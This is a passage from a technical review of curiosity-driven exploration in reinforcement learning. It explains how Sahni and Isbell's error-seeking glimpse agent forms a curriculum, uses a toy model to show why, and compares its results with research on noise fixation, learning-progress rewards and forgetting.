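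The condition of equal noise is easy to break. Loredo's example is measurements that count events, where the noise usually depends on signal strength. *Bayesian experimental design for the active nitridation of graphite by atomic nitrogen* (2011) compared maximum entropy sampling with direct maximization of information on a small test problem. With constant noise, the two methods were equivalent. When the noise was largest in the middle of the range, maximum entropy sampling began there and did worse on average than choosing measurements at random.

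A formula that David MacKay published in 1992 shows how large the loss can be. A tutorial for the software library laplax uses it to choose training examples for a neural network. For Gaussian noise, it comes to

information gained = ½ log₂(1 + model variance / noise variance)

where the model variance is the model's own uncertainty about the value it is predicting. Suppose this variance is 4 at two places, but the noise variance is 1 at the first and 16 at the second. The expected squared errors are 5 and 20, so an error-seeking agent prefers the second place. The information gained there is 0.16 bits, compared with 1.16 bits at the first.

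One remedy is to choose by expected improvement instead. *Dynamic Trees for Learning and Design* (2009) compares a form of MacKay's approach, which measures where the prediction has the highest variance, with Cohn's rule, which measures where doing so should most reduce the variance averaged over all inputs. Cohn's rule does better when noise is unequal. It also accounts for what a measurement reveals about other places, which the squared error under a window leaves out. However, the learner has to estimate the effect of a measurement before making it.

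Researchers often assume equal noise for convenience. *Approximation of differential entropy in Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2025) describes additive Gaussian noise as a convenient substitute when the detailed structure of the noise is unknown. Sahni and Isbell's fixed variance is a similar assumption. It does little harm in the gridworld because the enemies follow fixed rules and the memory receives the agent's moves, so irreducible noise should be close to zero for every kind of object. Another glimpse or more training can therefore fix the cause of nearly every large error.

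### Learning the scene and learning the rules

The best place to look also depends on what one wants to know. *Optimal experimental design* gives the example of a sensor measuring a substance that drifts and spreads from an unknown source. The sensor's best position for locating the source is quite different from its best position for predicting the later concentration at a particular spot.

A glimpse in the gridworld can likewise both update the memory's picture of the current scene and provide training data from which the memory learns how such scenes work in general. Sahni and Isbell mention both benefits, but their derivation covers only the first. The shift from walls to enemies happened over thousands of training iterations, so it has more to do with the second.

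Suppose the fixed cell in the two-cell scene gets a new random value at the start of every episode. The first glimpse of it in each episode then always provides 1 bit about the present scene, however long training lasts. But it soon stops teaching the memory anything general, because the only rule to learn is that the value never changes during an episode. The reward for that first glimpse nevertheless stays at 0.125 throughout training.

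Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which raw error is a fair substitute for how much a world model will learn. The model must be able to learn the material, and training must improve it steadily without requiring the material in a particular order. The gridworld probably meets the first condition. It less clearly meets the second, since the errors for walls and the goal rose again while the window stayed on the agent. Sahni and Isbell's conjecture that the curriculum produced the better pictures also implies that order matters. If so, a large error can be a poor guide to what the memory can learn next. For example, an enemy may produce large errors long before the memory represents walls well enough to predict where the enemy will bounce.

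## How falling errors produce a sequence

The glimpse agent turned its window to enemies last, about 20,000 iterations into training, although they are the hardest objects in the gridworld to predict. One would expect an agent that looks for its largest errors to start with them. Sahni and Isbell write that the agent tries to focus on the parts of the scene that are hardest for the memory to reconstruct, and that in doing so it creates a curriculum of increasing difficulty.

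At the start of training the memory gets everything wrong, so a wall square and an enemy square produce about the same error. The difficulty of learning an object shows only later, in how slowly its error shrinks. The reward depends on the current error, not on how fast it will shrink, so an error-seeking agent begins with whatever produces the most error under the window and has no built-in reason to start with difficult objects or easy ones.

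### Why walls came first and the agent second

In the gridworld, that was the walls, which produce large and reliable errors because they are long. If an untrained memory predicts 0 everywhere, the glimpse agent earns 0.5 for a window containing one enemy and 1.5 for a window containing three wall squares. A wall also stays where it is, and a window placed one square off still contains part of it. This matters for a policy that learns by trial and error, because the same choice has to be rewarded repeatedly before training favors it.

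Once the memory had learned to record walls, the agent became the better source of reward, because the memory had not yet learned what each of the agent's moves does. Until it learns this, the agent seems to move to one of the four neighboring squares at random. The best forecast is then 0.25 for each square, and the reward for a window that covers all four is ½ × (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) = 0.375. When the memory has learned to use the moves, it can predict the right square with certainty, and the reward drops to 0.

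This explains why the window moved to the agent after the walls and why it eventually moved away, but not why the enemies came later, since the memory could not predict them at the start either. By iteration 20,000 the enemies were the only objects left to model, which is a good reason to look at them then, but they were just as unmodeled at iteration 10,000, when the window moved to the agent.

A possible answer is that enemies are harder to find. This is an inference from the set-up, and Sahni and Isbell neither propose nor measure it. The glimpse agent is rewarded for an object's error only if the window lands on the object, so a large error is of little use when the agent doesn't know where the object is. Suppose the window has seen both the agent and an enemy once and returns nine steps later. An agent that moves at random keeps doubling back and will typically be about three squares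 from where it was, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. An enemy that travels in a straight line may be nine squares away, or somewhere else if it has bounced.

The direct evidence for this is thin. In the replayed test episode, the window reached the agent at step 8 and an enemy only at step 14, but those figures come from two different points in training, and at the first, the policy had already stopped seeking out the agent. A counterargument is that if the board holds several enemies and only one agent, a randomly placed window will hit some enemy more often than the agent. A simple experiment could help settle this by starting each enemy on the same square in every episode, so that the policy can learn where to look, and checking whether it moves on to enemies earlier.

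### A toy model

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to get a sequence out of these ingredients. Let the reward for looking at a target be

reward = area × chance of finding it × current error

All errors start at 1. In each round, the window goes to the target with the largest reward, and the look multiplies that target's error by a fixed factor. A factor of 0.5, for example, halves the error.

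| Target | Area | Chance of finding it | Factor per look | Starting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Agent | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Enemies | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The values are illustrative. They were not measured but chosen to reproduce the published order, so the match with the gridworld is no evidence that the model is right. The model can show which differences between objects can produce an order, and what happens when one of those differences changes.

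| Round | Walls | Agent | Goal | Enemies | The window goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.500 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.300 | Walls |
| 2 | 2.250 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.300 | Walls |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.300 | Walls |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.300 | Agent |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.480 | 0.450 | 0.300 | Walls |
| 6 | 0.281 | 0.480 | 0.450 | 0.300 | Agent |
| 7 | 0.281 | 0.288 | 0.450 | 0.300 | Goal |
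| 8 | 0.281 | 0.288 | 0.135 | 0.300 | Enemies |
| 9 | 0.281 | 0.288 | 0.135 | 0.240 | Agent |
| 10 | 0.281 | 0.173 | 0.135 | 0.240 | Walls |
| 11 | 0.141 | 0.173 | 0.135 | 0.240 | Enemies |
| 12 | 0.141 | 0.173 | 0.135 | 0.192 | Enemies |

The window first looks at the four targets in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 8. Between those rounds, it returns to earlier targets whenever their remaining error is again the largest available, so the order of first looks is much tidier than the full list of looks.

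The window always makes its first visits in order of the targets' starting rewards, from highest to lowest. A target keeps its starting reward until the window visits it, so the window reaches it only after pushing every more rewarding target below that level. Getting below 0.3 takes four looks at the walls, two at the agent and one at the goal, so the window first looks at the enemies in round 8. How quickly the memory learns each target affects when the window first reaches the others, but not the order in which it reaches them.

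So the toy model has no preference for easy things. It goes from easy to hard because the large, findable target happens to be one that the memory learns quickly. If the enemies filled 20 squares instead of one, their starting reward would be 6 and the window would begin with them, even though they are the slowest target to learn. The gridworld's curriculum may also go from easy to hard simply because its big objects stand still and its moving objects are small.

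Area also affects how long a stage lasts. Walls that filled only one square would still come first, with a starting reward of 0.9, but the window would leave them after one round. The other three targets are all the same size, so only the chance of finding them sets their order. If the window were certain to find everything, the agent, the goal and the enemies would tie at 1.

Learning speed matters most late in the run. Each look at the enemies removes only a fifth of their error, so they get six of the ten looks from round 11 to round 20, and their share settles at slightly more than half over a very long run. A heat map of this model late in training would show the window mostly on enemies, although they were neither the largest nor the easiest source of reward at the start.

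### Changing one number at a time

If the enemies are made as easy to find as the walls, with a chance of 0.9, their starting reward rises to 0.9. They now come in round 4, ahead of the agent in round 5, and the goal is delayed until round 11. The enemies still move the same way and are just as slow to learn.

Next, suppose the memory cannot learn the agent's moves, so that the agent's factor is 1. The window still spends the first three rounds on the walls. In round 4 it moves to the agent, where the reward stays at 0.8, so it never reaches the goal or the enemies. The same might have happened in the gridworld if Sahni and Isbell had not fed the agent's moves to the memory, since a randomly moving agent would then have stayed unpredictable.

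If the enemies have a factor of 1 instead, as if they moved at random, the first seven rounds are the same as in the original run. In round 8 the window reaches the enemies and stays there, because every other reward is below 0.3 by then. An observer who watched only the early rounds would see an orderly curriculum and could not tell that the window would get stuck on the enemies.

The toy model is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose rewards the learner discovers only by choosing them. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where rewards decline, as when a listener grows bored with songs of one genre. If an option's reward falls only when the learner chooses it, always taking the largest current reward gives the highest possible total, a result the paper credits to Heidari and colleagues.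 The glimpse agent's greedy strategy therefore collects surprise well in the toy model, but it may not train a memory well.

The guarantee fails when some options also lose value while the learner is not choosing them. The learner may then do better by taking a smaller reward that is about to disappear and leaving the larger one for later. In the worst case that Seznec and colleagues construct, with rewards between 0 and 1, always taking the largest reward earns at least 25 points less over 100 rounds than the best strategy. This could happen in the gridworld, because a glimpse aimed at a wall may also include part of the goal, which lowers the goal's error even though the window was not aimed at it.

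### Forgetting

Errors only fall in the toy model, but in the gridworld the errors for the walls and the goal rose again while the window was on the agent. We can imitate this by making the error of every target outside the window grow by 10 percent per round, up to a maximum of 1. The window still reaches the targets for the first time in the same order, but it returns once more to the walls and once more to the agent, which delays the enemies' turn from round 8 to round 10. If the errors double each round instead, the curriculum stops. From round 4 on, the window alternates between the agent and the walls and never reaches the goal, because each of the two recovers its reward while the window is on the other.

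Whether a world model forgets depends largely on whether it keeps training on old material. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained agents on small grid puzzles one after another. Without stored experience from the first puzzle, an agent's score on it fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 after it learned the second. When the agent kept all its past experience and continued training on it, the world model still predicted which situations in the old puzzles brought reward, but the policy forgot one puzzle out of four. Each result comes from only three runs.

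Sahni and Isbell's training was in effect closer to the first arrangement, although its fixed set of recordings makes it look like the second. The memory's loss covers only what lies under the window, so a recorded frame full of walls does not refresh the memory of walls if the window is on the agent.

An error-seeking agent does eventually repair such damage, because a forgotten object produces errors and errors bring reward, but it acts late. *Curiosity-Critic* points out that a reward computed only from the current observation gives the agent no incentive to protect what its model has already learned. The window returns to the walls only when their error again brings the most reward. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a more deliberate remedy for agents that learn a series of tasks. It rewards the agent for visiting states that the previous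 task's model predicted well, and penalizes it for staying where the current model is already accurate. Together, these send the agent towards things it used to know.

### One network for every object

The toy model also gives each target its own error, as if a separate memory handled each one. In Sahni and Isbell's system, the same networks handle all four kinds of object, and improving one prediction can make another worse.

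Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out what sharing does to a very small learner. It faces two situations, each with its own correct action, and one of its adjustable numbers affects both. Write J₁ and J₂ for the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. Under ordinary trial-and-error training they change at the rates

rate of J₁ = 2 J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

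rate of J₂ = 2 J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is what the learner gains from practice in that situation, and the second is the interference. Suppose the learner is right 30 percent of the time in the first situation and 10 percent in the second. The rates are then 0.069 and −0.003, so it improves in the situation it already handles better and gets slightly worse in the other. The interference fades only when the learner has nearly mastered the first situation, and by then it is so bad at the second that progress is extremely slow. With eight situations, the learner passes through a series of plateaus, each lasting exponentially longer than the one before.

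The plateaus occur only when both learning about one situation interferes with learning about another and the learner's own success determines how much useful training it gets. Schaul and colleagues found that the plateaus disappear if the learner has separate parameters for each situation, or if it practices actions at random regardless of how well it is doing.

The second condition does not hold for the memory in the gridworld, because the window brings it more examples of whatever it predicts badly. The glimpse agent is more likely to meet it. This agent learns by trial and error, uses one policy for all objects, and gets a reward for an enemy only when it finds one. A policy that has become good at finding walls gets plenty of practice with walls and very little with enemies. Training would then change the chance of finding a target, which the toy model treats as fixed, and the window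 could go through distinct stages even if the memory learned everything at a steady pace. Sahni and Isbell's curves cannot distinguish this explanation from the one based on falling errors.

### Surprises that come back

The map starts each episode empty, so even a fully trained memory has to find the walls again, unless they are always in the same places. A wall therefore produces surprise only once per episode. An enemy can produce surprise repeatedly, because the enemy's recorded position drifts from the true one whenever the step module makes a mistake.

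Over an episode these repeated surprises add up. If a wall brings a reward of 0.6 at the first glimpse and nothing afterwards, while an enemy brings 0.1 at every glimpse, the enemy is worth more after seven looks and four times as much after 24. So the window might end up preferring enemies just to keep the map up to date, even if the memory is no longer learning how they move. The toy model has no episodes, so it doesn't capture this accumulation.

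Other researchers have designed the reward so that old surprises return. In *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018), agents playing Atari games earned a reward for each new place they visited on a grid laid over the screen, and the grid reset at the start of every game. Without the reset, an agent that explored a hallway before finding a key might have no reason to go back to the locked door there, because the hallway would have permanently lost its novelty.

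Both timescales seem useful. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards. They used each reward to gather experience for the same type of world model, then tested how well the model supported new tasks. The best reward in visual tasks whose skills build on one another was Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. Plain prediction error also did well in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools.

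### A policy that lags behind the errors

In the toy model, the window is given every target's reward and switches as soon as another target's reward is higher. The real glimpse agent has to learn by trial that looking at walls is no longer rewarding. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) calls this problem over-commitment. The agent learns to seek out something new, then has to unlearn the habit after the novelty has worn off.

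The glimpse agent's input makes the unlearning harder, because the map records where things are but does not directly show how well the memory currently predicts each kind of object. Similar maps can therefore bring a large reward early in training and almost none later. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, found that such shifting rewards are hard for a policy to optimize, and that agents explored better when they also received the statistics used to compute the reward, such as a count of earlier visits. Their rewards were for reaching rarely visited states, not for prediction errors. In the gridworld, the equivalent would be to give the glimpse agent a running score of the memory's error for each kind of object.

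It is hard to choose how far back such a score should reach. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment close to the toy model. An agent repeatedly chose one of four numbers to observe, and a separate simple learner estimated each of them. One number was constant, two were random noise around zero, and one drifted slowly. Ideally, the agent would soon stop observing the constant number, leave the noisy ones once it had estimated their averages, and then spend most of its time on the drifting one.

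The constant number could start anywhere between −50 and 50, while the others started at zero, so it produced by far the largest errors at first, much as the walls did. In one set of tests, the learners adjusted their own learning rates and the reward was a running average of the error, for which Linke and colleagues tried six lengths. With the four longest, the early errors dominated the average, and the agent kept preferring the constant number after it had nothing left to learn about it. With the two shortest, the agent preferred the noise. It did not settle on the drifting number with any of the six lengths.

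An agent can avoid much of the lag by planning. Shyam and colleagues trained several world models and treated disagreement among them as a sign that there was still something to learn. Before acting, their agent used these models to plan a new exploration policy, so it did not rely on actions that had brought reward earlier. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot using this method reached the far end within 40 episodes. A robot that used the same kind of disagreement as an ordinary reward, and learned from past experience which actions brought it, was only about halfway by then. If the glimpse agent lagged in a similar way, some of the thousands of iterations it spent on walls were due to its policy changing slowly, and its memory may have been ready for the next object well before the window moved.

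## Unpredictable objects and rewards for learning progress

In the gridworld, the window moved off the walls once the memory had learned to predict them, and later moved off the agent for the same reason. If an object stays unpredictable, the window never leaves it. This problem, noise fixation, is the oldest objection to using surprise as a reward, and it led Schmidhuber to reward learning progress instead. Other researchers call it the white noise problem or the noisy TV problem, which is named after a thought experiment about a screen full of static.

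### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment with actual agents. For most of the study, they trained agents with prediction error as the only reward, including on 48 Atari games. With one measure of that error, the agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of those games. The researchers saw no fixation on noise in the Atari games, perhaps because the games contain little randomness.

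To provoke it, Burda and colleagues used a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Once these agents had found the goal, they had a task reward to draw them away from the television, but a glimpse agent trained only on surprise has no task reward.

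One of the two tested methods measures the error only in features that help identify the agent's last action. This should filter out noise that the agent does not affect, such as leaves moving in the wind, but not a picture that changes because the agent pressed a button.

A better world model would not solve the problem. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent will seek out the most random events. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for an imaginary machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between learning whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display of random digits and colors running. It already knows the display's probabilities, so watching the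 display teaches it nothing. Every policy that maximizes discounted surprise still chooses the display, whatever the discount factor. If the reward is discounted information gain instead, the best policy is to learn about the alarm, so the fixation on noise in this example comes from the reward itself.

An object does not have to be random to have this effect. Burda and colleagues name three other possible causes: a poor learning algorithm, a world model too simple for the material, and a partial view. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) describes a case of partial view in small mazes of connected rooms, where the agent sees only a cone in front of it. When the agent turns, it sees things it could not have predicted from its previous view, however long it trains. Agents with a prediction-error reward turned more and moved forward less than agents with Blad and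 colleagues' own reward. In the largest maze, which had six rooms, their advantage over agents with no curiosity reward almost disappeared. A map that records earlier views, like Sahni and Isbell's, should remove part of this error, because the agent could then predict what it had already seen behind it.

### An observer in a room with four behaviors

The experiment by Kim and colleagues resembles the gridworld, except that some of its objects really are unpredictable. An observer stands at the center of a simulated room and can only turn its gaze. At each step it either keeps still or turns left or right by 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees. In each quarter of the room, one or two plain spheres perform one behavior, and the observer can see at most one behavior at a time.

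A static sphere never moves, a periodic one goes back and forth between two points, and a random one keeps changing direction unpredictably. The remaining behaviors imitate living things, and Kim and colleagues call them animate:

- In reaching, a sphere visits the objects in its quarter one after another.
- In chasing, one sphere pursues another, which escapes when it gets too close to the edge.
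- In mimicry, one sphere moves at random and a second copies its path after a delay.
- In peekaboo, a sphere hides when the observer looks at it, peeks out if the observer keeps looking, and comes out when the observer turns away.

Each animate behavior has a strict version and one with some added randomness, which makes eight settings. Kim and colleagues ran each setting in two worlds. The mixture world contained one static, one periodic, one random and one animate behavior. The noise world contained three random behaviors and one animate one.

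### Four rewards

Ideally, the observer's reward would be the improvement in its world model on everything worth learning:

ideal reward = average error before the update − average error after it

The observer cannot compute this, because it would have to test the model on all the material after every step, including material it has not yet seen. Kim and colleagues compared cheaper substitutes. In the formulas below, p is the probability that the world model gives to what the observer sees next:

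error-seeking reward = −log p

novelty reward = 1 / √(number of earlier visits)

disagreement reward = variance of the predictions of several world models

progress reward = log p(new model) − log p(old model)

The error-seeking reward treats every error as something the model can learn from. In the experiment, this reward was the prediction error itself, without the logarithm.

The novelty reward is based on the assumption that unfamiliar observations are informative. Because positions vary continuously and rarely repeat exactly, Kim and colleagues used Random Network Distillation instead of counting how often each observation had occurred. In this method, one network has fixed random settings, and a second learns to imitate its output. The second network imitates well only on familiar observations, so its error measures novelty. A randomly moving sphere produces the most varied observations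 and remains novel by this measure for a long time.

Disagreement between models is meant to disappear once there is nothing left to learn. Models that have all seen enough of a random sphere should converge on the same average forecast, even though that forecast will usually be wrong. Kim and colleagues had enough computer memory for only three models, and these did not converge on the random spheres.

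The progress reward compares how well two versions of the same world model predict one observation. If the newer version predicts it better, the model has been learning about this kind of thing. On a random sphere, both versions do equally badly, so the reward is near zero. It is difficult to choose how old the older version should be. Suppose the error on a chasing sphere falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.8 over 2,000 updates. Comparing the model with its version from one update earlier gives a reward of 0.0001, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between glimpses, while going back 2,000 updates gives 0.2. Kim and colleagues call the approach of going back a fixed number of updates δ-progress. It requires storing every version in between, and they found it impractical to store more than three, so they stored one.

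Their own method, γ-progress, stores a single old model and moves it slightly towards the new one after every update:

old model ← γ × old model + (1 − γ) × new model

The rule applies to each adjustable number in the network. With γ = 0.9995, the value in all the experiments, the old model lags about 2,000 updates behind on average, during which the observer takes about 8,000 steps.

### Fixation, indifference and a passing interest

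Kim and colleagues measured performance as the inverse of the world model's final error, divided by the same measure for an observer that turned at random. A value of 1 means the observer did no better than random looking. The error covered only behaviors with something to learn, so failing to predict random spheres did not itself lower an observer's score, though watching them could, by taking time away from the learnable behaviors.

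| Reward | Performance, mixture world | Performance, noise world | Indifference | Noise fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-progress, one update | 2.2 | 2.46 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Error-seeking | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

An observer showed "noise fixation" if, in the noise world, its ratio of attention to animate behaviors to attention to other behaviors was more than two standard deviations below the ratio for random looking. The error-seeking observer showed it in all eight settings and the γ-progress observer in none. Even in the mixture world, where only one behavior in four was random, the error-seeking observer did worse than one that turned at random.

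With one-step progress as its reward, the observer never fixated on noise, but in seven settings its attention was about the same as if it had looked at random, a failure Kim and colleagues call indifference. The old and new models were often too similar for their difference to guide the observer. Since both progress rewards use the same idea, most of the gap between 2.46 and 13.79 probably comes from how well each one estimates progress.

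The γ-progress observer turned to the animate spheres early in training, watched them much more than the others for a while, and looked at them less once its model could predict them. The error-seeking observer's attention showed no such rise and fall, because the random spheres never became predictable. For much of training, an observer's pattern of attention up to that point predicted its world model's final performance better than the model's performance up to that point did.

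The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The 13.79 figure has a standard error of 5.29, and the performance results use only the best five of ten random seeds, which hides how often each method failed. Kim and colleagues also made prediction easier than it would be from images. An oracle, a part of the program with access to the simulator, supplied the exact positions of the spheres in view. The world model used a separate network for each group of spheres that affect one another, and the researchers specified the groups. They had first tried a single network for all the spheres, but it did not work.

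The reward, rather than the division of the model, seems to explain where the observer looked. In a statistical analysis of 371 runs, γ-progress strongly increased attention to animate spheres relative to random ones, error-seeking reduced it, and dividing the model had no significant effect. The model's design may still determine whether the observer can learn from what it watches.

### Progress estimated by a second network

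Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, revised in 2026, estimate progress without keeping an old world model. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. The first is an ordinary world model that predicts the next observation. The second predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. It learns this from a short list of recent observations, actions and errors. The reward is

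reward = predicted log error before the update − actual log error now

For the coin in the two-cell scene, both terms settle at the logarithm of 0.25, so the reward is zero. Because of the logarithms, the reward measures proportional improvement, so halving a small error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

The second network averages over many past errors. Hou and colleagues argue that this average is necessary because a comparison with a single earlier model can be negative even when the world model has gained information. They prove that their averaged reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and that, under an additional condition, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

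They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, which is somewhat stronger than what they prove. A lower bound does not guarantee that the larger of two rewards comes with more information. The analysis also assumes independent Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere, but a television is a problem because it is noisier than the rest of the room. The proof averages over possible settings of the world model, while the second network averages over recorded errors. The theorem is a reason to expect the method to work, but only the experiments can show whether it resists noise.

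In the first of these, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random image of another digit. The reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method that subtracts estimated noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps. Until then, its rewards for the two transitions differed enough to draw an agent towards the random one. Another method, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones, kept giving higher rewards for the random images.

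The second test was a 3D maze with 2,176 positions to visit. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 positions on average. They visited 1,340 when a random photograph replaced an agent's view whenever it stood idle. Both were the best results in their condition. In the maze without noise, they visited about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited with the best competing method.

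The method's drawback is clearer in a control task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Without noise, the method covered 76.5 percent of the possible states and came fifth of seven, well behind disagreement among several models, which covered 91.2 percent. When the agent could trigger random observations, the method's coverage fell only to 67.0 percent and it came first, while disagreement fell to 61.0 percent and came second. So the method is worth using mainly where one expects noise.

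In tests on Atari games, Hou and colleagues again showed the agent random photographs when it idled. This lowered Learning Progress Monitoring's score by 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. The strongest competing method on the ordinary version of Space Invaders lost its entire score when the photographs were added. Learning Progress Monitoring ranked first in four of the six comparisons with and without noise.

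They also tried Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are very hard to find. The intrinsic reward declined as the agent exhausted the areas it knew, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when it entered a new area. A progress reward can therefore also produce stages if the agent keeps reaching new material.

### Where progress rewards fail

One-step progress looks worse in *Curiosity-Critic*, which tests several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always show the same pattern of 200 pixels, and the other half show a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the error-seeking agent's world model had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give 7.07, so the model had learned nothing useful there. Rewarding one-step progress lowered the error to 2.94, but random movement lowered it further, to 2.35. The improvement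 after a single update is a very noisy measure of what remains to be learned.

The best result that did not use inside knowledge of the noise, 1.86, came from a different reward:

reward = current error − estimated error that will remain after training

A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors that remain just after each update. Its estimate came within 5 percent of the true noise level of the random cells by step 400, long before the world model had learned the predictable cells. Judging how hard something is to predict seems easier than predicting it, at least when the noise covers half the world and is equally strong throughout that half.

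Learning progress can also be hard to estimate outside grids. Amayuelas and colleagues report that, for this reason, a progress reward did worse than plain prediction error in WorldLLM, an agent that keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment.

Delayed learning is harder to handle because it can look like noise. A network's error sometimes stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. As Blad and colleagues point out, a reward based on falling error is zero on such a plateau, and negative if the error temporarily rises. An agent that follows this reward may leave just before the error would have dropped. The critic has a similar weakness. It learns from the current model's errors, so it may treat an error that has not fallen yet as one that never will.

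Blad and colleagues propose measuring changes inside the network instead. Training adjusts the network's numbers a little after each example, and a running average of these adjustments shows which numbers keep moving in a consistent direction. The reward is high for examples that strongly affect those numbers. Random examples push the numbers in inconsistent directions, so their effects largely cancel out. With this reward, agents could still solve the six-room maze in which prediction error had stopped helping. But none of the experiments includes a case where the network learns while its error stays flat, so it is unknown whether the method detects delayed learning. Blad and colleagues discuss Learning Progress Monitoring but did not run it.

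In another of their experiments, the choice of reward changed the order in which a network practiced four groups of images. The network had to memorize labels for the images, and a policy chose which group to practice. The error-seeking policy focused on the groups in order of initial error, from highest to lowest. With either the new reward or a simple measure of falling error, the policy began with the group that had the lowest initial error and generally favored whichever group was improving fastest, so it moved roughly from easy to hard. Neither order made the network learn noticeably faster than choosing groups at random.

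Forgetting also causes a problem for progress rewards. If the gridworld's window had used γ-progress, the slowly changing old model would have predicted the forgotten walls better than the new one. Seeing a wall would then have earned a negative reward just when the memory needed new views of walls. Blad and colleagues' simple measure avoids this penalty because it rewards the size of any change in error, whether the error rises or falls.

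A reward based on an exact measure of learning can still favor the wrong behavior. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent that can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One reward they analyze adds up how much the probability of each of the 16 possible answers changes at each step. The agent gets 1.875 for learning all four bits at once, but 3 for learning three bits separately, because each of those steps adds 1. Rewarding information gain avoids this problem, since the agent gets 4 bits of reward for learning all four and 3 for learning only three.

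### Enemies that move by rules

The enemies in Sahni and Isbell's environment follow fixed rules, so they are closer to Kim and colleagues' chasing spheres than to their random ones. This is why the sequence could reach its last stage without the window settling on something unlearnable.

The window's late concentration on enemies was probably the last stage of a curriculum rather than fixation on noise, although the memory's view of the enemies was so limited that they could have acted like noise for it. In the gridworld, error-seeking produced more accurate pictures than random looking, whereas in both of Kim and colleagues' worlds, the error-seeking observer ended up with a worse model than random looking produced. Better glimpses during the test may explain part of the gridworld advantage, but error-seeking would have been unlikely to beat random looking if the window had concentrated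 on unlearnable objects.

If attention to enemies later fell, as Kim and colleagues found for animate spheres, that would be more direct evidence that the memory had learned how enemies move. Continued attention would be only weak evidence that it hadn't, since the window might keep returning to enemies just to keep the map up to date.

In the toy model, rewarding the fall in error instead of the error itself does not change the order of first looks: walls, agent, goal, enemies. It delays the first look at the enemies from round 8 to round 13, because the memory learns them slowly. If each look removed only 1 percent of their error instead of 20 percent, the progress-seeking window would not reach them until round 25, while the error-seeking window would still reach them in round 8. If the enemies were truly random, the progress-seeking window would never go to them, and the error-seeking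 window would get stuck on them.

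## Stages of attention in other curious agents and in infants

Sahni and Isbell's timeline comes from one small board and possibly a single run. Other researchers have seen curious agents go through stages in a simulated playroom, on a baby's play mat and in an arena with tools. Psychologists have also measured what keeps infants and adults interested, but mostly over minutes, while children develop over months and years.

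### A simulated playroom

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated square room ten meters wide. The agent is a sphere with a forward-facing camera. It can move forwards and backwards, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two meters. Such an object is "in play". The room contains one or two objects from a set of 16 plain shapes, such as cones and cylinders. The agent receives no task reward.

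The main world model infers an action from the images before and after it and from the neighboring actions. It classifies each part of the action, such as the turning speed or the upward force on a cone, as negative, close to zero or positive. Haber and colleagues had the model infer actions partly because predicting every pixel of the next image is hard. They also tried a second world model that predicts a compressed form of the next image.

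Another network, the self-model, predicts how large the world model's loss will be. It receives the last two images and a possible next action, and estimates the loss at each of the next T steps. Before every move, the program draws 1,000 actions at random and scores each one:

score of an action = sum of the predicted losses over the next T steps

The program is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. It therefore seeks errors, like the agent that moved the window in the gridworld, but it also explicitly forecasts its own errors.

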